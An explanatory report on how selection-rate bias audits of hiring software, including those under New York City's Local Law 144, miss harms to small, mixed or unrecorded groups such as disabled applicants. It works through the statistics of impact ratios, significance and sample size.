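# Harms to small and diverse groups that aggregate audit statistics miss

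## How a selection-rate audit works and whom it leaves out

Many employers use software to sort job applicants. The software may score résumés, rate recorded interviews or turn questionnaire answers into a recommendation, and a person may never review the applicants it ranks lowest. It can favour one demographic group over another without anyone intending it. The standard check is a bias audit, which compares the software's outcomes between groups. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software moved forward and looks for any share far below the highest.

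A selection-rate audit works tolerably well for large groups whose membership is recorded, but badly for groups that are small, whose members differ so much that a tool may work for some and fail others, or whose membership nobody recorded. A tool can exclude people in these groups and still pass its audit. Disabled people often meet all three conditions.

A single selection rate for "disabled applicants" would average over people in very different circumstances. The main US statute, the Americans with Disabilities Act, covers anyone with a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, anyone with a record of such an impairment, and anyone whom an employer treats as having one. Blindness, epilepsy, depression, dyslexia, a severe stammer and the loss of a hand can all meet that definition, but they have very little in common in how they affect an applicant's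 use of hiring software. A timed typing test is an obstacle for an applicant with one hand but usually not for one who stammers, while the opposite may well be true of a scored video interview. Disability is also a social category, which is even looser than the legal one, because some people who meet the legal definition do not think of themselves as disabled, and others hold that badly designed surroundings disable them more than their bodies do.

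### Selection rate, impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its assessed applicants whom a tool selects or moves forward. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

selection rate = number selected from the group ÷ number assessed in the group

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

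Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 men and selects 200, and assesses 500 women and selects 90. The men's selection rate is 0.20 and the women's is 0.18. Men have the higher selection rate, so their impact ratio is 1.00 by definition, and the women's is 0.18 ÷ 0.20 = 0.90.

The usual standard for judging an impact ratio in the United States is the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The women in the example pass, with a ratio of 0.90. If the tool had rejected ten of the women it selected, and the men's figures had stayed the same, the ratio would have fallen to 0.80, which still passes.

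Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, trace the four-fifths threshold to an effort by federal agencies to standardize their guidance on employment tests. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed employment discrimination, several agencies issued differing guidance on the tests that employers gave to applicants. In 1978 four of them, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), agreed on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, only employers whose test had an adverse impact on a protected group had to validate it, which meant showing by technical study that the test was related to the job. The agencies therefore had to decide what counted as adverse impact, and they settled on four-fifths as a practical way to direct their attention to serious discrepancies.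 They called it a rule of thumb and expressly disclaimed its use for resolving individual complaints.

Courts have mostly not treated a ratio below 0.8 as proving a case or a ratio above 0.8 as defeating one. Raghavan and Kim's main statistical complaint is that the ratio measures how far apart two selection rates are but not how easily chance could have produced the gap. They compare two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women, a ratio of 0.67. The first hired 30 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants, and the second hired three of ten men and two of ten women. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths rule would have flagged it for adverse impact on men. Courts faced with figures like these turn to formal methods such as Fisher's exact test, which calculates how probable a gap of the observed size would be if selection had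 nothing to do with group. With small groups, those methods have low statistical power, meaning a poor chance of detecting a real disparity.

Developers of hiring software have adopted the four-fifths ratio as a measure of legal compliance. Raghavan and Kim consider this a clear mistake about the law, and they add that the ratio was never intended as a target for tuning models.

### A bias audit under Local Law 144

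New York City has gone furthest in requiring this calculation by law. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to substantially assist or replace human discretion at any stage from first screening to promotion. Enforcement began on July 5, 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance for employers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

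The auditor starts with historical data, the records of how the tool assessed real candidates. Several employers may pool their records, even if they were hiring for different kinds of job, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has not defined statistical significance here, and its only requirement for test data is an explanation of where they came from.

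That latitude has allowed some audits that give no information about how a tool treats anyone. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed all 116 audits under the law that they could find, published in 44 reports. Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data; the researchers could not tell which the rest used. Some of the test data consisted of applicant scores from a random number generator, and another set gave identical selection rates for every group. Pooled historical data are better, but readers often cannot tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

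Next the auditor sorts candidates into categories. The city takes these from the EEO-1, a form on which larger employers have reported their workforce to the EEOC every year since 1966. The form asks for the number of male and female workers in ten broad job categories and the number of workers of each race and ethnicity (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The city's version has two sex categories and seven race and ethnicity categories, and the auditor must also combine these into fourteen intersectional categories, such as Black women or Asian men. If a candidate's sex, race or ethnicity is missing, the auditor may not guess it from a name or use software to infer it.

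The calculation itself is the one already described, done three times over. Section 5-301 of the Rules of the City of New York, *Bias Audit*, includes a worked example of a tool that screens résumés. These are some of its rows:

| Category | Assessed | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
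| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The tool selects men and women at almost the same rate. Among racial groups, the lowest selection-rate ratio is 0.84. A ratio falls below 0.8 only when the audit combines sex and race, and that category contains seventeen people. If the tool had selected eight of them, the ratio would have been 0.90.

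Some tools score each candidate and leave the employer to decide how to use the score. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, then calculates each category's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who scored above that median. The scoring rate replaces the selection rate in the impact ratio. In the city's example, which uses a "culture fit" score for 168 applicants, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82.

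The median is a convenient dividing line, but it is a poor model of hiring. Employers set their own cut-offs, and one with many applicants may interview only the top tenth. A group could have exactly half its members above the median and none in the top tenth, and its ratio would still look acceptable. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to measure disparities along the whole range of scores.

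Small groups can also make the denominator unstable. In the "culture fit" example, the highest scoring rate among the intersectional categories is 75%, shared by Hispanic or Latino men and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. The second category has four people, three of whom scored above the median. If the fourth had too, the highest rate would have been 100% and the ratio for white men would have fallen from 0.47 to about 0.35, with no change in how the tool treated them. By the city's definition no impact ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined had at least one that did, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

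Finally, the employer publishes a summary of the audit on its website, or a link to one. The summary must give the audit date, the data source, the number of candidates, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio of each category, and the number of people whose category is unknown. The employer must also notify candidates that it uses such a tool.

Local Law 144 sets no passing ratio. An employer complies whether its audit shows a ratio of 0.4 or 0.98, and the department's guidance confirms that the law doesn't require any particular action on the results. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but a different city agency handles those complaints. Auditors and vendors have issued their own verdicts. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools to have "passed", in some cases without demographic data for the great majority of applicants. They found no published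 audit by that firm that recorded a failure.

### Whom the calculation leaves out

The city's rule lets an auditor omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must still give the category's number of applicants, its selection or scoring rate, and the auditor's reason for the omission, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio. But a reader who only scans the listed ratios for figures under 0.8 won't see whether the omitted group falls below that threshold.

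In the city's own example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for the seventeen Native American or Alaska Native women. They are 0.7% of applicants, so the exemption allowed the auditor to omit their category. Crossing sex with race is meant to reveal combined disadvantage, but it also makes such omissions more likely because it divides applicants into smaller groups. Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants are nearly 5% of the people in the example's race table, but the women among them are only 1.2% of the applicants in the intersectional table, which puts them below the exemption's threshold.

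Oddly, the threshold is also based on a group's share of the data rather than its number of people. In the "culture fit" example, a category of four men makes up 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor has to report a ratio for them. But the auditor may omit a category of up to 199 people in a pool of 10,000, or up to 1,999 in a pool of 100,000.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, report that auditors justify these omissions by saying the groups are too small for meaningful statistical analysis. That is a fair reason to omit a group of seventeen people, where one extra selection moves the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90, but not a group of 1,999. The two work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for complying with the law, and they want the city to delete the 2% rule. In their census figures for New York, eight of the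 sixteen combinations of race and sex each fall below 2% of the population, and those eight contain about 346,000 people in total. Deleting the rule would increase the number of ratios reported, though in small applicant pools many of the new ones would be as unstable as the one for the seventeen women.

Gerchick and colleagues found that published audits often used the exemption to leave out impact ratios for Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander applicants and for American Indian or Alaska Native applicants. They also cite an earlier search by Wright and colleagues, who collected 13 audit reports with 386 places for an impact ratio. A fifth of these had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups, and 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Results were less favorable in Gerchick and colleagues' larger review, where 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. All of those low ratios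 came from breakdowns by race or by race and sex together, and none came from breakdowns by sex alone. Finer categories revealed disparities that coarser ones hid, which is some reason to worry about the categories for which nobody calculated a ratio.

People of unknown category drop out too. The résumé example has 250 of them, about 9% of everyone the tool assessed, and the auditor has only to state their number. In real audits such gaps are normal: 83% of those in the review lacked race or sex information for some applicants, and several lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues measured what this could do to the results. Let *x* be the number of people of unknown category. If all of them belonged to one group, and the tool had rejected every one, that group's true selection rate would be

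number selected ÷ (number assessed + *x*)

and if the tool had selected every one, it would be

(number selected + *x*) ÷ (number assessed + *x*).

Dividing both figures by the highest reported selection rate gives a lower and an upper bound for the impact ratio. In the city's résumé example, with *x* = 250, the ratio for women as a whole is between 0.81 and 1.17. For Native American or Alaska Native women, it is between 0.05 and 1.84, a range too wide to be useful.

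Across the published audits that disclosed how many applicants were of unknown race or sex, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound under 0.8. That is a worst case, which assumes that all the missing applicants came from one group, and Gerchick and colleagues concede this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. Both assumptions could be wrong, since people who decline to state their race or sex may differ from those who state it.

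Local Law 144 does not require audits to cover disability, age or pregnancy. Auditors may add categories, but nearly every audit in the review covered only the required ones, and Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws include disability. The law addresses disabled candidates only in the notice to applicants, which must explain how to request a reasonable accommodation (a change to a process that lets a disabled person take part on equal terms) under other laws. The audit does not have to report whether anyone received an accommodation or how those people then fared. The 2% exemption would limit the benefit of adding disability to the required categories. If 150 of 10,000 applicants said they were disabled, the auditor could omit their ratio.

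This choice of groups was in use before New York adopted it. The company pymetrics sold a screening tool that assessed applicants through short computer games. Wilson and colleagues examined the tool in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) and found that its software held its models to the four-fifths rule for the seven race and sex groups the company tested. That result does not show how the tool treats applicants who are blind or have a tremor.

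This gap stems from the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the 0.8 threshold. They cover race, sex and ethnic groups, and by their own terms do not apply to the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, the older federal law against disability discrimination. The EEOC's guidance on the Americans with Disabilities Act treats them as inapplicable to that law too. No federal agency, then, ever adopted 0.8 as the standard for a fair outcome for disabled applicants. Disability law relies on a screen-out rule, which concerns criteria that deny a person an opportunity because of a disability and does not depend on comparing group rates.

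### Federal rules at the end of 2026

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main reasons are that the guidelines allow liability for unequal outcomes alone, whatever the employer's likely intent, and that fear of this liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. Under the opinion, unequal outcomes matter only where they indicate a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The EEOC planned to make its withdrawal of the guidelines effective in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and has since sent it to the White House for review, as reported in Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers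 employment, still provides for disparate-impact claims, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring them.

On December 8, 2026, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring employers to file EEO-1 reports. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports raise constitutional problems and that companies had misused the data to favour some groups in hiring. The dissenting commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, said that the change would make discrimination harder to prove (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*, 2026). The vote does not repeal Local Law 144, but the city still defines its audit categories by reference to a form that employers will no longer have to file. A separate EEOC proposal, listed in the National Law Review, could matter more to auditors. It would end the duty to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. An employer that stopped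 collecting such records would have more applicants of unknown category, and New York's ban on inferred data would prevent an auditor from guessing their categories.

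## Small groups: real disparities that cannot reach statistical significance

The significance tests that courts use alongside impact ratios keep auditors from faulting a tool for differences due to chance. But when a group is small, a tool can reject every member and the result may still not be statistically significant.

### The test behind the audit

A significance test starts from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the tool treats both groups alike. The auditor then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the data if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, if the p-value is below 5%, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and reports a statistically significant disparity.

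For two selection rates, the usual method divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap to expect from chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people assessed in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 means a p-value under 5%.

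In the earlier illustration, a tool selected 200 of 1,000 men and 90 of 500 women. The z-score is 0.92 and the p-value is about 36%, so gaps like this would be common even if the tool were fair. If the tool had assessed ten times as many men and women and selected them at the same rates, the women's impact ratio would still be 0.90, but the z-score would be 2.92 and the p-value would be under 0.5%.

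A two-sided test like this one counts gaps in either direction, while a one-sided test counts only gaps that disadvantage the group. The one-sided test reaches the 5% level at a z of 1.64, so it detects harm more easily, but it is valid only if the auditor chose the direction before looking at the data.

The 5% convention limits false alarms but not missed disparities. A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a disparity of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Power rises with the size of the group and, for a given impact ratio, falls as the tool becomes more selective.

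### From total exclusion to a halved rate

Suppose a tool normally selects 20% of applicants but rejects everyone in one group. If it treated the group like everyone else, each member would have a 0.8 chance of rejection, and all *n* members would be rejected with probability 0.8 to the power *n*. That is 5.5% for thirteen people and 4.4% for fourteen. In a group of thirteen, therefore, even the rejection of every member is not statistically significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

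Rejection is weaker evidence of exclusion when nearly everyone gets rejected. At a selection rate of 5%, a group needs 59 people before the rejection of all of them is statistically significant, and at 2% it needs 149.

Total exclusion is also the easiest disparity to prove. Suppose instead that the tool halves the group's chances, selecting 10% of its members against the usual 20%. If the comparison group is so large that the auditor effectively knows its rate, the number of people needed is

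n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

where p₀ is the usual rate, p₁ is the group's true rate, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The first term in the brackets allows for the spread of results that a fair tool would produce, and the second for the spread around the group's lower rate. With these figures the formula gives (1.96 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.3)² ÷ 0.01, or about 108 people. If the comparison group is no larger than the group itself, each needs about 199.

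The table gives illustrative figures for other selection rates. The figures for total exclusion are based on a one-sided test, and those for a halved rate are based on a two-sided test at 80% power.

| Usual selection rate | People needed to show total exclusion | People needed to detect a halved rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 29 |
| 20% | 14 | 108 |
| 10% | 29 | 239 |
| 5% | 59 | 500 |
| 2% | 149 | 1,283 |

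A halved rate is an impact ratio of 0.5, far below the four-fifths line. A group exactly on that line, with 16% selected against 20%, would need about 750 people for the disparity to be detected. New York's 2% exemption, however, can remove groups that are large enough to test. In a pool of 10,000, an auditor may omit a group of 199 people, which is more than enough to detect a halved rate at a 20% selection rate.

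An auditor can also fix the group size and solve for the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap the audit would reliably detect. For a group of 50 and a usual rate of 20%, that gap is about 14 percentage points, so the group's true rate would have to be 6% or less.

New York's worked résumé example has a much higher selection rate, which makes disparities in small groups easier to detect. Even so, a one-sided test against white men would reach significance only if the tool selected four or fewer of the seventeen Native American or Alaska Native women. Selecting five, an impact ratio of 0.56, would fall just short of significance.

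Auditors who collect their own data can do these calculations beforehand. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) provides formulas for selection rates and several error rates. It recommends sampling each group in proportion to how much its results vary, so the samples may differ in size. For rates of 10% and 20%, its method gives about 165 people from the disadvantaged group and 220 from the other. The number of people needed also depends on the measure. In the paper's example of a model that predicts income, testing for a gap in true positive rates (the share of qualified people whom a model approves) took about 1.6 times as many people as testing for a gap in approval rates.

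When the comparison group is very large, their formula gives 71 people, compared with 108 from the formula above. Their figure is lower because it uses only the variation at the group's lower rate and leaves out the wider variation that a fair tool would produce at 20%. For small groups, it is safer to plan with the larger figure.

### Where researchers have found the boundary

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates, for each group size and overall rejection rate, the share of a group that a tool would have to reject before a test at the 5% level could detect a disparity. If a tool rejects half of all applicants, it would have to reject nine members of a group of ten. If it rejects 90%, the test can never detect a disparity in a group of fewer than 35, and can detect one in a group of exactly 35 only if the tool rejects every member.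 The paper calls the range below that size the "no-power" zone. Its threshold of 35 is higher than the 29 in the table because its test is two-sided, which leaves only 2.5% for error in each direction.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) defines an audit's resolution limit as the smallest disparity it can detect in a group of a given size. The limit can also be stated as the group size below which an audit cannot detect a given disparity, which is more useful to an auditor studying a small group.

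*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses simulated records to show how gradually the chance of detecting a real disparity rises with group size. The underlying decision rule approved 85% of qualified people in a large reference group but only 70% of those in each small group. The paper then trained a model on the records and measured how often a test at the 5% significance level detected this 15-point gap. The test detected it in about 9% of cases with five qualified people per group, 52% with 30, and 95% with 120. These sizes count only qualified people, and each group as a whole was about four times as large.

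The 9% is only slightly higher than the test's false positive rate. In a companion experiment, the same test found a gap in 7% of groups where the researchers had planted none. With five qualified people, the test could barely distinguish a substantial disparity from no disparity.

Even large datasets can contain groups too small for real disparities to reach statistical significance. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) built a clinical benchmark with 12,000 synthetic patients for each of 16 diseases. They divided the patients by 15 characteristics, such as race, income and insurance, and by three combinations of these. The median size of the resulting 78 subgroups was 308 patients in the test data. Fifty-four had fewer than 500, and the smallest, Black uninsured patients, had 30.

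Their measure of unfairness is the larger of two gaps between groups, one in the share of sick patients the model flags and the other in the share of healthy patients it flags by mistake. They state that detecting a gap of 0.05 with 80% power takes roughly 8,000 patients per group, but their figures conflict. Their table gives 73% power at 8,000 patients and 88% at 12,000, which puts the requirement between the two. It also gives a minimum detectable difference of 0.065 at 500 patients and 0.046 at 1,000, which implies that about 850 would be enough. This discrepancy would shrink if the power figures count all patients and the detectable-difference figures count only those who have the disease. The standard formula, with the 30% reference rate the paper uses elsewhere, gives about 1,300 per group. The median cell is too small by any of these figures.

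The benchmark also found no significant gap between the sexes or between age groups for any of the 16 diseases, but the two results mean different things. The average gap was 0.034 between the sexes and 0.113 between age groups. For age, the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect was about 0.33, so the lack of significance is no evidence that the model treated age groups alike. The largest gap, 0.70, was between combinations of race and insurance. The smallest of these groups contained about three patients with the disease, and Roy and colleagues had planned no significance test for this gap.

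They sensibly recommend printing the minimum detectable difference next to every result, but their own estimates of it are rough. Of the 15 characteristics, 12 had gaps below the estimated minimum, yet 10 of those still reached significance for most diseases. The estimates use only the smallest cell for each characteristic, so they are probably too high for characteristics with several larger cells.

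### Testing many groups at once

If a tool is fair, an audit that tests one group has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is much higher when an audit tests New York's fourteen intersectional categories, and would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, if the tests were independent.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of the fourteen groups must have a p-value of 0.36% or less. At a selection rate of 20%, this raises the number of people needed to show total exclusion from 14 to 26, and the number needed to detect a halved rate from 108 to about 202. Both the clinical benchmark and *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* use a milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups an audit flags. It reduces power less than Bonferroni but still requires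 stronger evidence than a single test.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that audits of combined categories need hypothesis tests because raw estimates become too uncertain as groups shrink. It adds that the tests must allow for overlap, since one person can belong to several groups.

Better corrections cannot remove the problem entirely. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) proves that testing whether the largest gap among many groups exceeds a threshold requires a number of records that grows at least in proportion to the number of groups divided by the square of the gap. Ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 groups, and each further characteristic doubles that number. Halving the gap quadruples this minimum number of records. The paper proposes a different fairness measure that should need fewer records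 but offers a weaker guarantee.

An auditor can avoid the correction by testing a single group, chosen in advance for a stated reason. This is often the best chance of finding a significant result for a small group, since searching through many possible subgroups makes such a result less likely.

### Pooling the records

An audit can include more people from a small group by covering more years or by pooling records from several employers. If an employer receives twelve applications a year from screen-reader users, it would need nine years of records to reach the 108 applications required to detect a selection rate of 10% rather than 20%. Nine similar employers pooling their records would reach that number in one year.

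Pooling over time assumes that the tool stayed the same. If the vendor changed the model or the interface in the fifth year, the audit measures an average of two tools and may understate a fault in the current one. Pooling also makes the people in the early records wait years for a result.

Pooling across employers assumes that their selection rates and applicants are similar, or that the analysis accounts for the differences. In the following illustration, two employers use the same tool, and it halves the selection rate of disabled applicants at both:

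| | Disabled applicants selected | Other applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 20 of 80 (25%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) |
| Employer B | 1 of 20 (5%) | 800 of 8,000 (10%) |
| Pooled | 21 of 100 (21%) | 1,800 of 10,000 (18%) |

In the pooled row, disabled applicants appear to do better than everyone else because most of them applied to employer A, which selects a far larger share of its applicants. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test corrects for this by comparing disabled applicants with others within each employer and then combining the comparisons. It keeps most of the benefit of the larger sample, but it fails if the tool harms a group at some employers and favours it at others, because the effects then cancel out.

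It also requires separate records from each employer, which outside auditors often can't get. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of models that predict reoffending and healthcare coverage, with different levels of access to the data. It found that common ways of protecting privacy, such as sharing fewer records or anonymizing them, can greatly increase the error in comparisons between groups. This problem especially affects small groups, because a person with an unusual combination of traits is easier to identify and so harder to include safely.

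### Borrowing strength from similar groups

A hierarchical model estimates each group's rate partly from that group's own records and partly from the records of other groups. The smaller the group, the more weight the others receive. In a simple version,

estimated rate = (n × group's own rate + k × rate in similar groups) ÷ (n + k)

where *k* sets the strength of the borrowing. If similar groups have a rate of 20% and *k* is 40, a group of 100 with no selections has an estimated rate of 5.7%. A group of ten with no selections has an estimated rate of 16%. Its impact ratio against a 20% comparison group would be 0.80, so it would pass the four-fifths rule.

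More elaborate models borrow information from groups that share some characteristics. They might estimate the rate for older Black women from the separate effects of age, race and sex, plus any evidence in the data about the combination. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports much more accurate estimates than the standard method of analysing each group separately, with reliable results even for groups of fewer than 25. This improves on the usual treatment of such groups, which is to drop them or merge them into a category such as "other".

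The model assumes that a small group resembles the other groups whose data it uses. That is often reasonable for an accuracy gap that builds up gradually across several characteristics, but much less so for a fault that affects only one group, such as a form that a screen reader cannot submit. The model would treat that group's repeated rejections as partly due to chance and pull its estimated rate towards the rate of people who could submit the form. The estimate for that group can be badly wrong even when the method reduces the average error across all groups.

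Newer models use the data to estimate how much to borrow from other groups. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of educational testing, notes that traditional models set this amount using a single measure of how much areas vary. It proposes a model that has a separate measure for each relationship and borrows less where areas differ. This should help when there is enough data to show the differences. But borrowing is needed because groups are small, and data from ten people provide little evidence that their group differs from the rest.

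### Tests that adapt to group size

Ferrara and colleagues instead propose a test whose method depends on the amount of data. It first counts the people selected and rejected, inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a standard large-sample test similar to the one above. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, which starts with a prior (an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which rates are plausible) and updates it with the group's results.

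The switch matters because the large-sample method can go badly wrong in tiny groups. In a census dataset, one group consisted of two girls under 18, and a model that predicted high incomes gave neither a favourable result. Because the two results were identical, the standard formula estimated no variation within the group. It placed the gap between −0.204 and −0.192, a range of only about one percentage point based on two people. The Bayesian method placed it between −0.190 and 0.488, which allows for severe harm or a large advantage.

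For a group of two people, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. The default prior gives equal weight to every rate from 0 to 100%, so its average is 50%. If neither person received a favourable result, the group's estimated rate is then 25%, slightly above the rate for everyone else in that dataset. Using a strong prior built from the training data shrank the interval to between −0.195 and zero. For a group of 1,522 people, every method gave almost the same interval.

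The size-adaptive test does improve on a fixed threshold. When the researchers divided a dataset of criminal defendants in 20 random ways, a fixed threshold of 0.1 flagged one small group in about half of the divisions, while their test found no violation for that group in any of them. Their test also detected a disparity in a large group that the fixed threshold missed. Still, the consistent result for the small group is only weak evidence that it faces no disparity, because a test with no power would also never find a violation.

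Some disparities are missed because of a poor choice of test. *FairTree* (2026) compares two tests for systematic differences in a model's errors. At moderate disparities, a test that shuffles group labels at random had almost no power, while a fluctuation test detected a meaningful share. The fluctuation test kept its power when the minority was 20% of a sample of 500, or 100 people. Auditors should use the more powerful test, but it cannot make the disparity statistically significant for the group of thirteen in the earlier example, because total rejection is already the most extreme result that group can produce.

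### Unresolved groups

A false alarm about a small group can also do harm, particularly if developers train a model to remove every gap they observe. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a training method that responds only to gaps with enough statistical support. Its measure, the significant excess, is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. A gap of 0.15 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.25 has a significant excess of 0.05. If the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.32, the excess is zero because the interval includes zero.

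The researchers tested the method on 1,000 German credit records, where an audit of about 31 subgroups certified almost no disparities. A version that penalized every gap, whether or not the evidence supported it, made the model's predictions no better than giving each applicant a 50% chance. The full method, with the penalty at the same strength, left the model's accuracy almost unchanged. In the artificial data, a different penalty on all gaps partly fitted noise, so it reduced the gap for the smallest groups by 0.090 in the training records but by only 0.037 in new ones. The full method, at similar accuracy, reduced it by 0.098 in the training records and 0.071 in new ones.

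The paper acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group may never gain enough statistical support, in which case the method's training does little to correct it. A looser significance level would protect more small groups but produce more false alarms. In the total-exclusion example, a 20% level would reduce the number of people required from fourteen to eight, but one in five fair tools could fail the test.

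A non-significant result therefore does not show that a tool is fair. Singh and colleagues suggest reversing the hypotheses, so that the auditor assumes the tool is unfair and has to find evidence against that. This test also requires a large group. If a tool selects 20% of people both overall and within a group, an auditor needs about 550 members of that group for an 80% chance of showing that their true selection rate is above 16%. A group of thirteen is too small for either test.

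*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends that auditors treat an uncertified group as unresolved and report its raw disparity, confidence interval, size, and the smallest effect they could have detected. They can then collect more data, pool groups, or adopt safeguards that don't depend on significance. If they suspect harm in a group too small to certify, the paper advises them to examine how the tool reaches its decisions, which features it uses, how group membership could affect the outcome, and the organisation's documented practice.

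## Mixed groups: harm to a few that disappears in an average

More records can solve the problem of sample size, but not the problem of a harm that falls on only part of an audited group. Because a selection rate is an average, it may hardly change when a tool shuts out some members of a group and treats the rest normally.

### The arithmetic of a mixed group

Suppose a group consists of two subgroups, and the first makes up a share *w* of it. The group's selection rate is

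group's rate = w × first subgroup's rate + (1 − w) × second subgroup's rate

More subgroups add more terms, but the result is still an average weighted by size.

Now suppose the tool rejects everyone in the first subgroup and selects people in the second at the same rate, *p*, as the comparison group. The first term is zero, so the group's rate is (1 − w) × p. Dividing by *p* gives

impact ratio = 1 − w

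The ratio is below 0.8 only if *w* is more than 20%. A tool could therefore reject every member of a subgroup that makes up a fifth of disabled applicants, or of four unrelated subgroups of 5% each, and still pass the four-fifths rule. If the tool halves a subgroup's chances instead of removing them, the ratio is 1 − *w*/2, and the tool fails the rule only if the subgroup makes up more than 40% of disabled applicants.

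If the rest of the group does slightly better than the comparison group, the harm can disappear completely from the group's average. In the example below, a tool selects 20% of non-disabled applicants. The 1,000 disabled applicants include 50 who use a screen reader, which is software that reads a screen aloud.

| | Assessed | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio to the 20% comparison rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
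| Screen-reader users | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Other disabled applicants | 950 | 200 | 21.1% | 1.05 |
| All disabled applicants | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1.00 |

The audit shows perfect parity. If the tool had selected exactly 20% of the other 950, the ratio would have been 0.95, which would still pass easily.

Fifty people are far more than the fourteen needed to show total exclusion at this selection rate. The employer's records contain the evidence, but the audit combines it with the results of 950 other people before anyone examines it. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the ratio would still be 1.00.

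### Why disability is prone to this

Trewin (2018), an accessibility researcher at IBM, set out this problem in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, when fairness research had barely considered disability. Trewin argues that disability differs in degree as well as in kind, often changes over time, and may combine with other disabilities in one person, so it is not a variable with a few distinct values. Someone with low vision may use a magnifier to get through a test that a blind applicant cannot complete at all. A person with multiple sclerosis may type quickly one month and slowly the next, so their results can depend on when they took the test.

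In Trewin's example, 1,000 people apply for a job, 50 of them disabled, and 20 are shortlisted for interview. Equal selection rates would put one disabled applicant on the shortlist. Five of the 50 use a screen reader or magnifier, and the online test is not fully accessible, so they answer slowly and the system ranks them low. If one of the other 45 is shortlisted, the disabled group has its expected share, although the five had no real chance. With only 2% of applicants selected, all five would usually miss out under a fair system too, so both averaging and small numbers hide the harm in this example.

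Trewin thinks testing every possible subgroup is impractical because there will rarely be enough people or enough detail about their disabilities. Trewin also considers individual fairness, the principle that similar applicants should get similar results. An auditor could check this without knowing who is disabled, but would first have to define "similar". A definition that includes the time taken on a test would build in the disadvantage the audit is supposed to find.

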